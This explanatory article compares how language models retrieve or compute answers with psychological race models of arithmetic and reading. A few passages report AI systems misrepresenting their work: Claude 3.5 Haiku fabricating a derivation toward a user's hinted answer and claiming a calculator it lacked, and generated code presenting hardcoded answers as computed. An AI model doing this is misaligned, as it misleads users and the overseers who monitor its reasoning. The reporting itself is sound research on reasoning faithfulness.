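# Race models of direct retrieval and step-by-step computation in language model answers

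## What does it mean for an answer to be retrieved or computed?

A large language model can arrive at a correct answer in two ways. It can retrieve the answer by recalling an association between question and answer that it stored during training, or compute it by working through intermediate results. Psychologists found both routes in people doing arithmetic, and some described them as a race in which memory and calculation start together and the faster one supplies the response. It is much less clear whether language models work this way, partly because the text a model produces is unreliable evidence of the route it took.

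A small puzzle shows the difficulty. The sum of all positive multiples of 3 or 5 below 1,000 is 233,168. Finding this sum is the first problem on Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming exercises, and the answer is easy to find online. Rosetta Code's wiki page *Sum multiples of 3 and 5* shows it as program output, and a programmer named Stence prints it under a few lines of C++ on a university web page. If the limit is 1,030 instead, the sum is 247,373, a number that almost nobody has had a reason to publish.

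To sum the numbers below a limit that are multiples of 3 or 5, one adds the sum of the multiples of 3 to the sum of the multiples of 5, then subtracts the sum of the multiples of 15, which were counted twice. For a limit of 1,000, this gives 166,833 + 99,500 − 33,165 = 233,168. For 1,030, it gives 176,988 + 105,575 − 35,190 = 247,373. A model may print these steps correctly for both limits even if it recalled 233,168 from memory and had to compute 247,373, and the printed text would not show the difference.

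### Inside the model

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and it writes them one at a time. It turns each input token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron processes information within each position (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*).

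No layer replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output, so every token position carries a running sum, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. If *e* is the vector a token starts with, and *a*ₖ and *m*ₖ are what the attention part and the perceptron of layer *k* contribute, then the stream after layer *n* is, leaving aside some rescaling,

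*h*ₙ = *e* + (*a*₁ + *m*₁) + (*a*₂ + *m*₂) + … + (*a*ₙ + *m*ₙ).

Whatever one layer writes stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it. A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers. It produces a probability for every possible next token. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

A forward pass has the same number of layers however hard the question is. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is a limit because each step of a search depends on the result of the one before, and the search stops only when it reaches its goal, which may take more steps than the model has layers. Writing out intermediate results lets the model take more steps. Once it has printed 176,988, that number is part of its input, and the next forward pass can build on it. Nwadike and colleagues cite Merrill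 and Sabharwal's idealised result that a model of this type can simulate any *t*-step computation on a Turing machine, the standard abstract computer, if it may write *t* tokens before answering.

A written derivation, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer. Reasoning models are trained to write long derivations, largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples.

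Researchers look beyond a model's text by studying its activations, the numbers its layers produce during a forward pass. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one piece of information, such as the upcoming answer, from those numbers. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) points out that the addition carries forward to every later layer because the residual stream is a running sum. Ablation disables a component to see which abilities the model loses. Forced answering cuts the written derivation short and makes the model answer at that point, which requires no access to the activations.

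A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond makes no use of the word. To show that a model uses what a probe finds, researchers have to change the activations and see how the output responds.

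### Three ways to an answer

The purest case of retrieval is a look-up table, a list of inputs with an output beside each. It has no answer for an input that isn't listed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that runs from 1×1 to 12×12 and so has no entry for 13×12. Some critics have described language models as roughly this, an enormous store of memorised patterns. Against them, the paper cites Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. When they retrained it with a quarter of the game tree missing from its data, 99.98% of its moves in ordinary games were still legal, compared with 99.99% before. A plain table could not do that, though a model might still use one for a particular question.

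Retrieval in a language model also tolerates rewording better than a table lookup does. Nwadike and colleagues use "memorization" only for near-exact recall of a token sequence, and "comprehension" for an association that still holds when the wording changes. If a model outputs 233,168 for a reworded version of the puzzle without adding anything up, that is comprehension under their definition. The route is still retrieval, because the answer was stored with the question.

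A model can also work out an answer in its activations without writing any of the steps, which is called latent computation. Lindsey and colleagues traced a short case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, while a direct link from Dallas to Austin was also active. Both steps in that chain are remembered facts, and someone who adds up multiples of 3 relies on remembered sums in the same way. The whole process is a computation because the answer passes through an intermediate result.

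Or the computation may run through the written text, with each line supplying something that a later forward pass needs and could not have produced by itself. Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*, cover silent and written computation with one pair of formulas. Given a question *x*, the model generates intermediate steps *z* and then an answer *a*:

*z* ~ π(· | *x*), then *a* ~ π(· | *x*, *z*)

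Here π stands for the model's probabilities and ~ means "drawn from". Li and colleagues call the reasoning explicit if the steps appear as text and implicit if they stay in the activations. In this notation, the answer can depend on the steps but doesn't have to. When *z* is a written derivation and the model would give the same answer whatever it had written, π(*a* | *x*, *z*) is simply π(*a* | *x*). *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes chain of thought as computation, where the text helps produce the answer, from chain of thought as rationalisation, where the text comes after the model has determined its answer.

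### Where the answer came from, and what the text did

Whether a model retrieved or computed its answer depends on where the answer came from. This is separate from whether the model needed the text of the derivation it printed. The two questions are easy to confuse, and people usually do so by assuming that an early answer was retrieved.

Suppose a probe can read 233,168 from the activations before the model has written its first line, and steering confirms that the model uses what the probe reads. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, call this a pre-committed answer, and the derivation that follows it post-hoc reasoning. The text, then, was not the source of the answer. Memory may have been, but so may a latent computation that finished before the writing began. In outline, the three ways compare like this:

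| Way to the answer | Can the answer be fixed before the text? | Can it survive removal of the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Yes | Yes |
| Latent computation | Yes | Yes |
| Computation through the text | No | Only by luck |

Retrieval and latent computation look the same on both tests. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Reasoning Theater*, a study of two large reasoning models. On MMLU-Redux, a broad multiple-choice exam, probes and forced answering often gave the final answer from the start of the derivation, long before the text revealed it. The researchers use the term "performative reasoning" for text that a model continues to write when it is already confident of its answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the answer emerged more gradually as the text went on. They suggest that the early answers are "likely" recalled, which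 is reasonable because many MMLU-Redux questions ask for a fact or a definition. But their methods measure when the answer becomes available, not how the model reached it, and a short silent inference could produce the same curve. They also found that larger models reach an early answer more often, and they attribute this to more knowledge stored in the weights. Another possible explanation is that larger models may be able to compute more before they write.

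A model might also need to write out a derivation to retrieve an answer. For example, writing "this is Project Euler problem 1" could prompt it to recall a number that the question alone did not. Finding that the answer depended on the written text would therefore not show that the model had calculated anything.

Cox and colleagues also distinguish between text a model needs to reach its answer and text that can change its answer. Removing the derivation tests the first, and replacing it with a misleading one tests whether written text can override an answer the model already has. When the task was to spot anachronisms in statements about history, all five of their small models kept at least 80% of their answers after an ellipsis replaced the derivation, but changed more than half when the researchers supplied a derivation with a planted mistake. A derivation could therefore change answers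 that had not required one. Even when a derivation does contribute to an answer, the model may also rely on processing that it never writes down, a limit that *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* acknowledges for its own selection of cases.

### Why the difference matters

A retrieved answer applies only to the question it was learned with, while a computed answer comes from a procedure that should also work for similar questions. Suppose a model correctly gives 233,168 as the sum of the multiples of 3 or 5 below 1,000. Only if it computed that answer is the result evidence that it can also find the sum below 1,030. Retrieval is not a defect in itself, and some questions can only be answered that way. Nwadike and colleagues give the example of an exam question that asks for the name of the fallacy that takes a lack of evidence as proof. The label "appeal to ignorance" cannot be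 derived from the question, so knowing it requires having seen it before.

Developers routinely make this kind of inference when they compare models on benchmarks, or standard tests, and treat a score on a few hundred maths problems as a measure of skill at maths. If the problems were in the training data, which researchers call contamination, the score may partly measure memory. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested for this on MATH-500, a popular set of 500 problems, by giving models the opening of each problem and checking whether they could complete it. When given the first 60% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, reproduced the remaining text exactly for 54.6% of the problems.

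*How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) audited this test and found both false positives and false negatives. False positives occur because the last few words of a problem are often predictable. Given 80% of the text, seven models exactly completed 6.2% of the problems from a 2026 competition that none of them can have seen. Given 60%, they completed none, so the Qwen figure is still valid. The test can also miss contamination, since two models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math showed almost no recall. Even a correct positive result is better evidence that a model memorized the question than that it retrieved the answer, because a model can recite a problem and then solve it.

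Project Euler gives more direct evidence, because its early problems are much more common on the web than its later ones. Adikari and Herath (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks*, asked three inexpensive models to write code for 992 of the problems and forbade them to insert known answers. Many of the programs returned a bare number anyway. Those numbers matched the published answer 44.3% of the time for problems 1 to 100, but only 0.1% of the time from problem 401 on. The models returned bare numbers in both ranges, but they had answers to remember only in the early one. Adikari and Herath ran each configuration only once, though chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

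More capable models still use recall. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which models rebuild public software projects from a specification, measures how much of the generated code matches the original in runs of 12 tokens. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each had 24 to 30 tasks in which more than half of the generated code matched. Eight other models had no such tasks, so the specifications alone are unlikely to explain the matches.

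The route also matters to anyone who reads the derivation. A correct derivation supports its answer whether or not the model used it, as the sums for the limit 1,000 do, but it can mislead readers about how the model reached that answer. People who monitor chains of thought for faulty logic or bad intentions need to know how the model reached it. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem involving the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out directly, along with an answer that a user had supposedly found by hand. The model wrote steps that led to the user's answer, but the researchers' analysis of its activations showed that it had worked backwards from that answer to an intermediate value that would fit. Without the hint, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation, though their method could have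 missed one.

Of the programs Adikari and Herath generated, 2,913 made no attempt at the computation, and 18 of those had a comment describing the value as the result of a computation. They expect a code reviewer who would question a bare number to accept one with such a comment.

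## How does instance theory describe a race between memory and an algorithm?

Psychologists studying mental arithmetic could not see whether a person had remembered an answer or worked it out either, but they could time the answer. Children learning to add count up one unit at a time, which is slow, while adults seem to know the sum at once. Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, explained this change without assuming that people get better at counting.

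Logan argued that beginners are slow because they lack knowledge, whereas most researchers at the time thought that practice gradually reduced the attention a task needed. A beginner starts with the computation route, an algorithm that solves any problem of its kind. Each solved problem also leaves a record in memory, so the beginner can later answer it from either the algorithm or the record. Eventually, every answer comes from memory. Logan calls a response automatic when it comes from memory in a single step, whether that happens on the 10th trial or the 10,000th.

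### Three assumptions about memory

Instance theory assumes that encoding and retrieval are both obligatory. Paying attention to a problem stores a record of it, even if the person doesn't intend to learn anything, and also retrieves whatever memory holds about it. Each encounter is stored as a separate record, called an instance, which contains the person's goal, the problem, how the person interpreted it and the response. Someone who has solved 8 + 5 forty times therefore has up to forty instances of it, rather than a single association that has grown stronger with practice.

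Obligatory memory processes can still be unreliable. People remember words better when they attend to the meaning rather than the lettering, and they remember less when they are doing something else at the same time. Retrieval can also be slow or fail, in which case the algorithm still produces an answer.

Because each record is of a particular problem, practice on 8 + 5 should not help with 8 + 6. The algorithm doesn't change. Adults can still add by counting, but they rarely need to.

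### Why more memories mean faster answers

Practice speeds up almost every task, by a lot at first and then by less and less. Psychologists usually described the curve with a power function,

*RT* = *a* + *bN*^(−*c*)

where *RT* is the response time and *N* the number of practice trials. The constant *a* is the part that no amount of practice removes, such as the time it takes to see the problem and press a key. The constant *b* is how much slower than *a* the first response is, and *c* is the rate of learning. By 1988 researchers had seen this pattern in tasks from rolling cigars to proving geometry theorems, and they expected any theory of skill to reproduce it.

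In Logan's theory, when a problem comes up again, all its stored instances begin racing to be retrieved at the same time. Each instance's finishing time is drawn at random from the same distribution, and the person can respond as soon as the first instance is retrieved. With *N* instances, retrieval time is therefore the minimum of *N* random draws.

Dice behave in the same way. The average roll of one die is 3.5. If you roll several dice and keep the lowest, the average is about 2.5 with two dice, 1.8 with four, and 1.3 with eight. Each extra die lowers the average by less because it helps only when it comes up lower than all the others. The results also vary less, since a single low roll is enough to make the result low.

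To get an exact power function, one needs a particular distribution. Logan used the Weibull, a flexible family that can take on the lopsided shape of real response times. It gives the probability that a single instance is still unfinished at time *t* as exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*), where *s* sets the time scale and *k* the shape. If the instances are independent, the probability that none of them has finished is this expression multiplied by itself *N* times:

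exp(−*N*(*t*/*s*)^*k*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*′)^*k*), where *s*′ = *sN*^(−1/*k*)

The result is the original distribution on a shorter time scale. The mean and standard deviation are both lengths of time, so they shrink by the same factor, *N*^(−1/*k*), and follow power functions with the same exponent, *c* = 1/*k*. If *k* is 2, quadrupling the number of instances halves both. A theorem about extreme values extends the result to a broad class of distributions when *N* is large.

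The shared exponent was the riskier prediction. Other theories of skill already implied a power function for the mean, but according to Logan, none implied anything about the standard deviation.

### Adding the algorithm

On every trial, the algorithm starts at the same time as the competing memories, and whichever process finishes first supplies the response. The distribution of the algorithm's finishing times stays the same however long the person practises, but the fastest memory retrieval gets faster, so memory wins increasingly often.

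The simplest version gives each process an exponential finishing time, which means that its chance of finishing in the next instant stays constant for as long as it runs. Let *A* be the algorithm's rate and *M* the rate of each of *N* stored instances. The algorithm is still running at time *t* with probability exp(−*At*), and all the instances are still running with probability exp(−*NMt*). The probability that nothing has finished is the product,

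exp(−*At*) × exp(−*NMt*) = exp(−(*A* + *NM*)*t*)

so the response time is also exponential, with a mean of 1/(*A* + *NM*). For memory to win at time *t*, nothing can have finished earlier and one of the instances must finish at that moment, which happens at rate *NM*. Summing over all possible times gives

P(memory wins) = ∫ *NM* exp(−(*A* + *NM*)*t*) d*t* = *NM*/(*A* + *NM*)

If *A* = 1 and *M* = 0.25, retrieving a single instance takes four times as long on average as running the algorithm.

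| Stored instances (*N*) | Memory wins | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 12 | 75% | 0.25 |
| 36 | 90% | 0.10 |

Memory can win most of the time even though any one memory is slower than the algorithm, provided there are enough of them.

Memory and the algorithm are equally likely to win when *N* = *A*/*M*. Halving the algorithm's speed would reduce this number from four instances to two. People should therefore stop computing hard problems sooner than easy ones, as long as the answers are equally easy to remember. In this version of the race, response time does not indicate which one won, because memory's share of the total finishing rate is the same at every moment. Trials that memory wins therefore take the same average time as trials that the algorithm wins.

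The exponential version fixes the exponent for retrieval at 1 and makes the standard deviation equal to the mean. Logan's data from people fit neither constraint, so he simulated the race with truncated bell curves. The algorithm averaged 350, 400 or 450 milliseconds, with three levels of variability, and retrieving a single instance averaged 400 or 500. Across all combinations, the algorithm won 21% of races after 16 presentations of a problem and 16% after 32. Even when retrieval averaged 500 milliseconds, slower than any of the algorithms, memory won 68% of races after 16 presentations. The simulated means and standard deviations stayed close to power functions with a common exponent, although the proof covers only races between identical competitors.

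### From counting to remembering

Logan tested the theory on two very different tasks. One was lexical decision, in which people see a string of letters and decide whether it is a word. He showed 24 people the same 10 words and 10 non-words 16 times each, and gave them other blocks in which every item was new. Their times for new items improved only slightly. For the repeated words, the fitted curve was *RT* = 485 + 101*N*^(−0.749) milliseconds, which falls from 586 at the first presentation to 521 at the fourth and 498 at the sixteenth. In a second experiment, which mixed old and new items, people responded faster to repeated non-words than to new words. They must have remembered the specific non-words rather than just answering "no" whenever a string didn't look like a word.

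The close fits are weaker evidence for a shared exponent than they appear. When Logan fitted the two curves for non-words separately in the first experiment, the exponent was 0.327 for the mean and 0.970 for the standard deviation. Forcing the exponents to be equal raised the typical error only from 10.9 to 12.2 milliseconds. A common exponent fits almost as well as two very different ones, so the data are consistent with a common exponent but give little reason to believe in one.

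Alphabet arithmetic is slower and closer to a child's first sums. People judge whether equations such as A + 2 = C are true, where the number is how many letters to count forward. At first, each extra count adds 400 to 500 milliseconds. Logan's subjects practised 80 equations, 72 times each, over 12 sessions, and by the end the number of counts made almost no difference to their response times. In a 13th session, they saw equations from the half of the alphabet they had not practised, and each count again added about 400 milliseconds. If they had only become faster at counting, the improvement would have carried over to the new letters.

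For equations with a 5, response times dropped abruptly after about 24 presentations instead of following the smooth curve the theory requires. Several people said they had deliberately memorised these equations because they were the hardest. Logan had done the same when he tried the task, remembering A + 5 = F by the name of the psychologist A. F. Sanders. Fitting separate curves to the trials before and after the drop reduced the typical error for true equations from 206 to 90 milliseconds. This better fit is consistent with a shift to memory, but the race model does not include a decision to memorise.

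This evidence does not distinguish a store of instances from a single association that gets stronger. To test the difference, Logan had some people alternate between judging whether a letter string was a word and whether it was pronounceable. Among those who began with the word question, alternating reduced the benefit of repetition. Yet they judged how often they had seen each string as accurately as people who had answered the same question throughout. If answering the two questions had had cancelling effects on one association, their frequency judgments should have been less accurate too. Results were less clear for people who began with pronunciation, and Logan concedes that memory could hold both separate records and an overall strength.

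Children also seem to differ in how readily they store particular answers. Marinelli, Angelelli and colleagues (2021), in *Ability to Consolidate Instances as a Proxy for the Association Among Reading*, measured how quickly 125 Italian fifth graders improved on a new paper-and-pencil task that they could solve by rule or from memory. The learning curves predicted how well the children knew their times tables and spellings that have to be learned word by word, but not how well they judged quantities or spelled by sound.

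### A race or a choice?

These experiments show that people shift from computing to remembering, but they do not show that the two ever run at the same time. A person might instead choose one route at the start of each trial and choose memory more often with practice, which is called selection. Models of reading aloud add another possibility, called blending, in which the outputs of both routes combine before the person responds.

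Selection turns the response times into a mixture of fast and slow trials. If a person uses the algorithm on a proportion *P* of trials, the variance of the times is

*V* = *P V*₁ + (1 − *P*)*V*₂ + *P*(1 − *P*)(*T*₁ − *T*₂)²

where *T*₁ and *V*₁ are the mean and variance for the algorithm, and *T*₂ and *V*₂ those for retrieval. The last term vanishes when the person always uses the same route and is largest when *P* is one half. Suppose that computing takes 4 seconds on average and remembering takes 1, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.3 seconds. Halfway through the switch, the overall standard deviation is about 1.7 seconds, more than at either end. In the exponential race, by contrast, it can only fall.

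Rickard (1997), in *Bending the Power Law*, pointed out a bulge of this kind in Logan's own alphabet data. Both the times and their standard deviations lay above the fitted curves in the middle of practice and below them at the end, most clearly for the equations with a 4 or a 5.

Rickard's alternative assumes that attention lets a person complete only one retrieval at a time. Each step of an algorithm retrieves a remembered fact, so the algorithm cannot run to completion alongside recall of the final answer. At the start of each trial, recall of the whole answer competes with recall of the algorithm's first step. Both become active until one is active enough to suppress the other and continue alone. Rickard also replaced the separate instances with one association per problem, which strengthens with use. On this view, each route has its own power function, but the combined data should not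 follow a power function.

To test this, he invented "pound arithmetic". To solve 4 # 17, one subtracts 4 from 17, adds 1, and adds the result to 17, which gives 31. Eighteen people practised 12 such problems for 90 rounds and reported after a third of the trials whether they had used the algorithm or remembered the answer. By about the 60th round, they reported remembering almost every time. For 41% of the problems, counted separately for each person, the person reported the algorithm up to a certain point and only retrieval from then on. A race would normally produce a more gradual change, with the algorithm still winning occasionally. However, Logan allows that people may abandon the algorithm once they trust their memory, which could make the switch more abrupt.

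The combined times deviated from a power function, but when Rickard sorted them by reported strategy, each set followed its own power function. *The strategy specific nature of improvement* (1998) reached the same conclusion from mental arithmetic experiments. The mean and the standard deviation of Rickard's combined data also had different exponents, with the mean falling more steeply for 16 of the 18 people. The two theories fit equally well overall, each accounting for 94% of the variance, but Rickard's needed nine adjustable parameters and Logan's needed five.

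Rickard's second experiment is harder to reconcile with a race. He used alphabet arithmetic with the numbers 3, 5 and 7. Counting seven letters takes much longer than counting three, so in a race, memory should have taken over soonest for the 7s. But people reported retrieval on 79.4% of trials with a 3, 79.1% with a 5 and 79.9% with a 7. Selection explains this easily, because recall competes only with the first step of the count, which is no harder when more steps follow. A race could give the same figures only if the answers to the longer problems were harder to remember by just enough to offset the slower counting. However, the trials that people called retrieval took equally long for all three numbers. Rickard's theory also fitted these data slightly better, with 10 parameters against 15.

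In the pound arithmetic experiment, people became faster at the procedure in general, which neither theory predicts. They took about 13 seconds to solve their first problems at the start, but about 8 seconds to solve new problems at the end. But their memory of the practised problems was extremely specific. When Rickard changed a practised problem such as 4 # 17 = ? into 4 # ? = 31, the error rate was 25%, close to the 28% for entirely new problems and far above the 2.4% for problems in their practised form.

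### Is the power law real?

Logan and Rickard both assume the power function but disagree about where it applies. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000) questioned the function itself. *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) summarises their objection that the power law is an artefact of averaging over people, who individually follow an exponential law more closely.

Under an exponential law, each trial removes the same fraction of the time that practice can still save, so a proportion exp(−*rN*) remains after *N* trials, where *r* is the person's learning rate. Under a power law, that fraction shrinks with practice. In an average over many people, fast learners soon have nothing left to gain and slow learners account for most of the later improvement, so the averaged curve levels off more gradually than a typical individual's. If learning rates are exponentially distributed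 across people with mean *m*, the average of exp(−*rN*) is exactly 1/(1 + *mN*), a power function, even though no individual follows one. Marinelli and colleagues fit power functions to individual children, but a good fit for one function doesn't show that another would fit worse.

A race could produce an exponential law if each of *N* instances either came to mind at once, with probability *p*, or not at all. The algorithm would then have to supply the answer on a proportion (1 − *p*)^*N* of trials, and the average time would fall exponentially as *N* increased.

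A slow start to improvement is a bigger problem for instance theory. In a clear majority of the tasks that *Refining the Law of Practice* examined, the data favoured a delayed exponential law, in which improvement begins slowly, speeds up and then tails off. Logan's race cannot produce this pattern, because a new instance saves time only when it beats the algorithm and all the earlier instances. The average saving from each new instance must therefore be smaller than the last, whatever the distribution of finishing times. If improvement speeds up at any point, one of the assumptions is wrong. The first encounters may leave poor records, the algorithm may be getting faster, or people may avoid using memory until they trust it. Any of these would be compatible with some kind of race, but not with the derivation from identical, independent instances.

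### Can people tell which route they used?

Rickard's evidence for selection relies heavily on people's reports of what they did, and those reports depend on the options offered. His participants could choose the algorithm, retrieval or "other", which they hardly ever chose. Compton and Logan (1991), whose experiments Rickard describes, also let people in an alphabet task report that they had counted and remembered at the same time. People chose this option on 24% of problems, compared with 20% for counting alone and 56% for remembering alone.

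People mostly reported both remembering and counting in the middle of practice, and those trials took longer than pure remembering but less time than pure counting. One would expect this if both routes were running at the same time, and Rickard acknowledges it as support for instance theory. It isn't decisive, because someone who tried one route and then the other might also report doing both. Times from the middle of practice would also tend to be intermediate under either theory.

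There is some reason to trust what people report, right after a problem, about how they solved it. In Rickard's alphabet experiment, the number of letters to count affected response times when people said they had used the algorithm, but not when they said they had used memory. Guessing could hardly have produced that difference. One participant in the pound arithmetic experiment reported using the algorithm almost exclusively to the end. He was among the fastest of the 19 at the start but the slowest at the end, and his times followed a smooth curve with no sign of a switch to memory.

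People seem to be worse at saying when a change took place. In *The role of awareness of repetition during the development of automaticity*, Speelman and Shadbolt (2018) had 34 people count the dots in patterns of 6 to 11 dots, each shown 90 times. Early in practice, every extra dot added about 230 milliseconds to their response times. By the third of five phases it added only 66, which suggests that people had begun to recognise the patterns. Afterwards, the researchers asked them in which of the 30 blocks the repetition had started to help. Their answers did not correlate with the point at which their response times became automatic.

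The question differed slightly from asking which route participants had used, because a familiar pattern might become easier to count before anyone remembers its number. It was also harder to answer than Rickard's, because his participants described a problem they had just solved, while these participants had to say when a gradual change had begun during the previous 540 trials.

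## How does the dual-route cascaded model combine two routes?

In a race, the slower process has no effect on the answer. Psychologists studying reading aloud developed a different kind of model, in which two routes produce the response together. A skilled reader of English can pronounce a familiar word by remembering how it sounds, and almost any string of letters by applying rules about which letters make which sounds. Coltheart, Rastle and colleagues (2001), in *DRC*, built both routes into a computer program called the dual-route cascaded model (DRC).

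The rules link graphemes to phonemes. A phoneme is a single speech sound, and a grapheme is the letter or letters that stand for it, so *sheep* has five letters but three graphemes: *sh*, *ee* and *p*. Coltheart (2006), in *Dual route and connectionist models of reading*, calls words that obey the rules regular and words that break them irregular. People can also read aloud non-words they have never seen, such as *biddle*.

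| Item | Looking up the word | Applying the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Regular word (*cave*) | Correct | Correct |
| Irregular word (*have*) | Correct | Wrong: rhymes with *cave* |
| Non-word (*biddle*) | No entry | Correct |

The lexical route, which looks up a whole word, is retrieval, and the non-lexical route, which applies spelling-to-sound rules, is computation. A correctly executed arithmetic algorithm always gives the right answer, but the reading rules give the wrong pronunciation whenever they disagree with an accurate memory of the word.

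### How activation flows

DRC consists of layers of units. Each unit stands for one thing, such as a letter in a particular position, a word's spelling, or a phoneme. Its activation rises as evidence for that thing builds up. Units excite the units they are consistent with and inhibit others, so a C in first position excites *cave* and inhibits *have*. The program updates all the units in steps called cycles.

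On cycle 1, the visual features of the print begin to activate letters. On cycle 2, the letters begin to activate words in a store of spellings. Each letter connects directly to every word that has it in that position, so the program does not search the store one word at a time. Coltheart argues that people can't search this way either. They need about 600 milliseconds to decide a string is not a word, which would leave at most 0.03 milliseconds for each of the 20,000 or more words a skilled reader may know. On cycle 3, the spellings activate a store of pronunciations, and on cycle 4, the pronunciations activate phonemes.

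The model is "cascaded" because each layer passes activation on as soon as it has any, so later layers start working well before the model has identified the letters. Activation also flows backwards, so a partly recognised word increases the activation of its own letters.

The non-lexical route starts on cycle 10 and works from left to right. It applies the rules to the first letter alone, then takes in another letter about every 17 cycles. In a four-letter string, the second letter enters on cycle 28, the third on cycle 45 and the fourth on cycle 61.

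Both routes feed the same phoneme units, where their contributions add up. The program responds when the phonemes reach an activation of 0.43, pronouncing the most active phoneme in each position. Its response time is the number of cycles it has taken.

### Three items in the model

For *cave*, the lexical route supports all three phonemes from cycle 4. The rules add support for the first phoneme from cycle 10, and once they have all four letters, both routes support the same pronunciation.

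For *have*, the lexical route again supports the correct phonemes from the start. The rules assign the vowel of *cave* only on cycle 61, when the final *e* becomes available to them. By then, the correct vowel has been gaining activation for more than 50 cycles, and *have* is so common that its units respond quickly. The wrong vowel therefore has little time to interfere. *Pint* is more difficult because it is rarer and the rules start supporting the vowel of *mint* on cycle 28.

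*Biddle* has no unit in either store, so the rules have to supply its pronunciation. The lexical route is still active because *riddle*, *middle* and *fiddle* each share five of its six letters. These words support every sound except the first, where the rules have to outweigh them. The DRC program reads only one-syllable words, so this example illustrates the theory and not a run of the program. But people do read non-words that resemble many real words faster than those that resemble few.

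Combining the routes takes careful tuning. If the lexical route is too strong, the program misreads non-words, and if it is too weak, it gives irregular words a regular pronunciation. The researchers chose the connection strengths and the late start of the rules to avoid both problems. DRC's ability to read regular words, irregular words and non-words is therefore weaker evidence for the model than a correct prediction about new data would be.

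### Adding up instead of racing

Early dual-route theories were race models. In 1973, Forster and Chambers proposed that readers start both routes at once and respond with whichever pronunciation is ready first. In 1977, Baron instead compared the routes to two hoses filling the same bucket, where the second hose helps even if it delivers less water than the first.

A simplified calculation shows how adding the two routes' contributions differs from a race between them. Suppose the lexical route alone would need 60 cycles to bring a phoneme to the threshold, and the rules alone would need 120. In a race with no random variation, the response takes 60 cycles whether or not the routes agree. If the contributions add up and the routes agree, the phoneme gains 1/60 + 1/120 = 1/40 of the threshold per cycle, so the response takes 40 cycles. If they disagree, suppose that each unit of activation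 the rules give to the wrong phoneme takes half a unit away from the right one. The right phoneme then gains 1/60 − 1/240 = 1/80 of the threshold per cycle, so the response takes 80 cycles.

| | Race | Blending |
|---|---|---|
| Routes agree | 60 cycles | 40 cycles |
| Routes disagree | 60 cycles | 80 cycles |

A faster response when both routes agree would not prove that the routes blend. If finishing times vary at random, adding a second competitor to a race also shortens the average winning time. In the exponential version of Logan's race, the rates of memory and the algorithm add together.

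Words on which the two routes disagree are more informative. Independent racing processes do not affect each other's speed, so a race takes equally long whether or not they agree. In a race, disagreement can only cause errors, which occur when the rules finish first and the reader rhymes *have* with *cave*. However, people usually pronounce irregular words correctly but slowly, as blending predicts. A race could explain the delay only if it included an extra step, such as a check that catches a wrong pronunciation before the reader says it.

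### Rare words and early irregularities

Irregular spelling mainly slows people down when a word is rare. In DRC, rare words gain activation more slowly in the lexical route, so the rules have more time to activate a wrong phoneme.

If the rules work from left to right, the position of the irregularity should matter too. Coltheart and Rastle (1994), in *Serial Processing in Reading Aloud*, tested this with 96 rare irregular words and 96 matched regular ones. Irregularity hindered reading steadily less as it moved from the first phoneme to the fifth. In a later experiment with one-syllable words, it hindered reading a lot in words like *chef*, less in words like *sown* and not at all in words like *steak*. According to Rastle and Coltheart (2000), in *Serial Processing in Reading Aloud*, the lexical route has often finished by the time the rules reach the *ea* in *steak*.

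Zorzi (2000), in *Serial processing in reading aloud*, reproduced this effect with a model that processes all the letters at once. In the one-syllable experiment, the words with early irregularities also had more unusual links between letters and sounds, which was enough to slow his model. Rastle and Coltheart conceded that they had ruled out parallel models too soon. They also pointed out that only second-position irregularities had slowed readers down, even though the vowels in the second- and third-position irregular words were equally unusual (−0.695 and −0.698 on a scale from −1 to 1).

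A follow-up experiment, which Coltheart cites as confirmation, was a better test because the researchers ran the competing models before collecting human data. They chose 52 rare irregular words and 52 regular ones so that the position of an irregularity was not confounded with how unusual it was. Of four models, including Zorzi's, only DRC predicted that irregularities would slow reading more in second position than in third (by 11.6 cycles versus 2.2). Thirty students then read the words aloud.

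| Position of irregularity | Irregular words | Matched regular words | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 553 ms | 526 ms | 27 ms |
| Third | 555 ms | 551 ms | 4 ms |

The extra time students took to read irregular words fit DRC's prediction, but the reading times themselves fit less well. DRC read irregular words faster when the irregularity came later in the word. The students read both groups of irregular words equally fast, and the difference shrank because they read the regular words matched to the second group more slowly. The researchers suggest that the two groups differed in their initial sounds, which could have slowed every response in one of them.

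The students also misread about 20% of the words with irregularities in second position, compared with 5% of the matched regular words. Almost all the errors in the experiment were pronunciations that followed the rules. Some may have occurred only because a student did not know a word such as *gauche*. In others, the rules could have outweighed memory, which can happen under blending as well as in a race.

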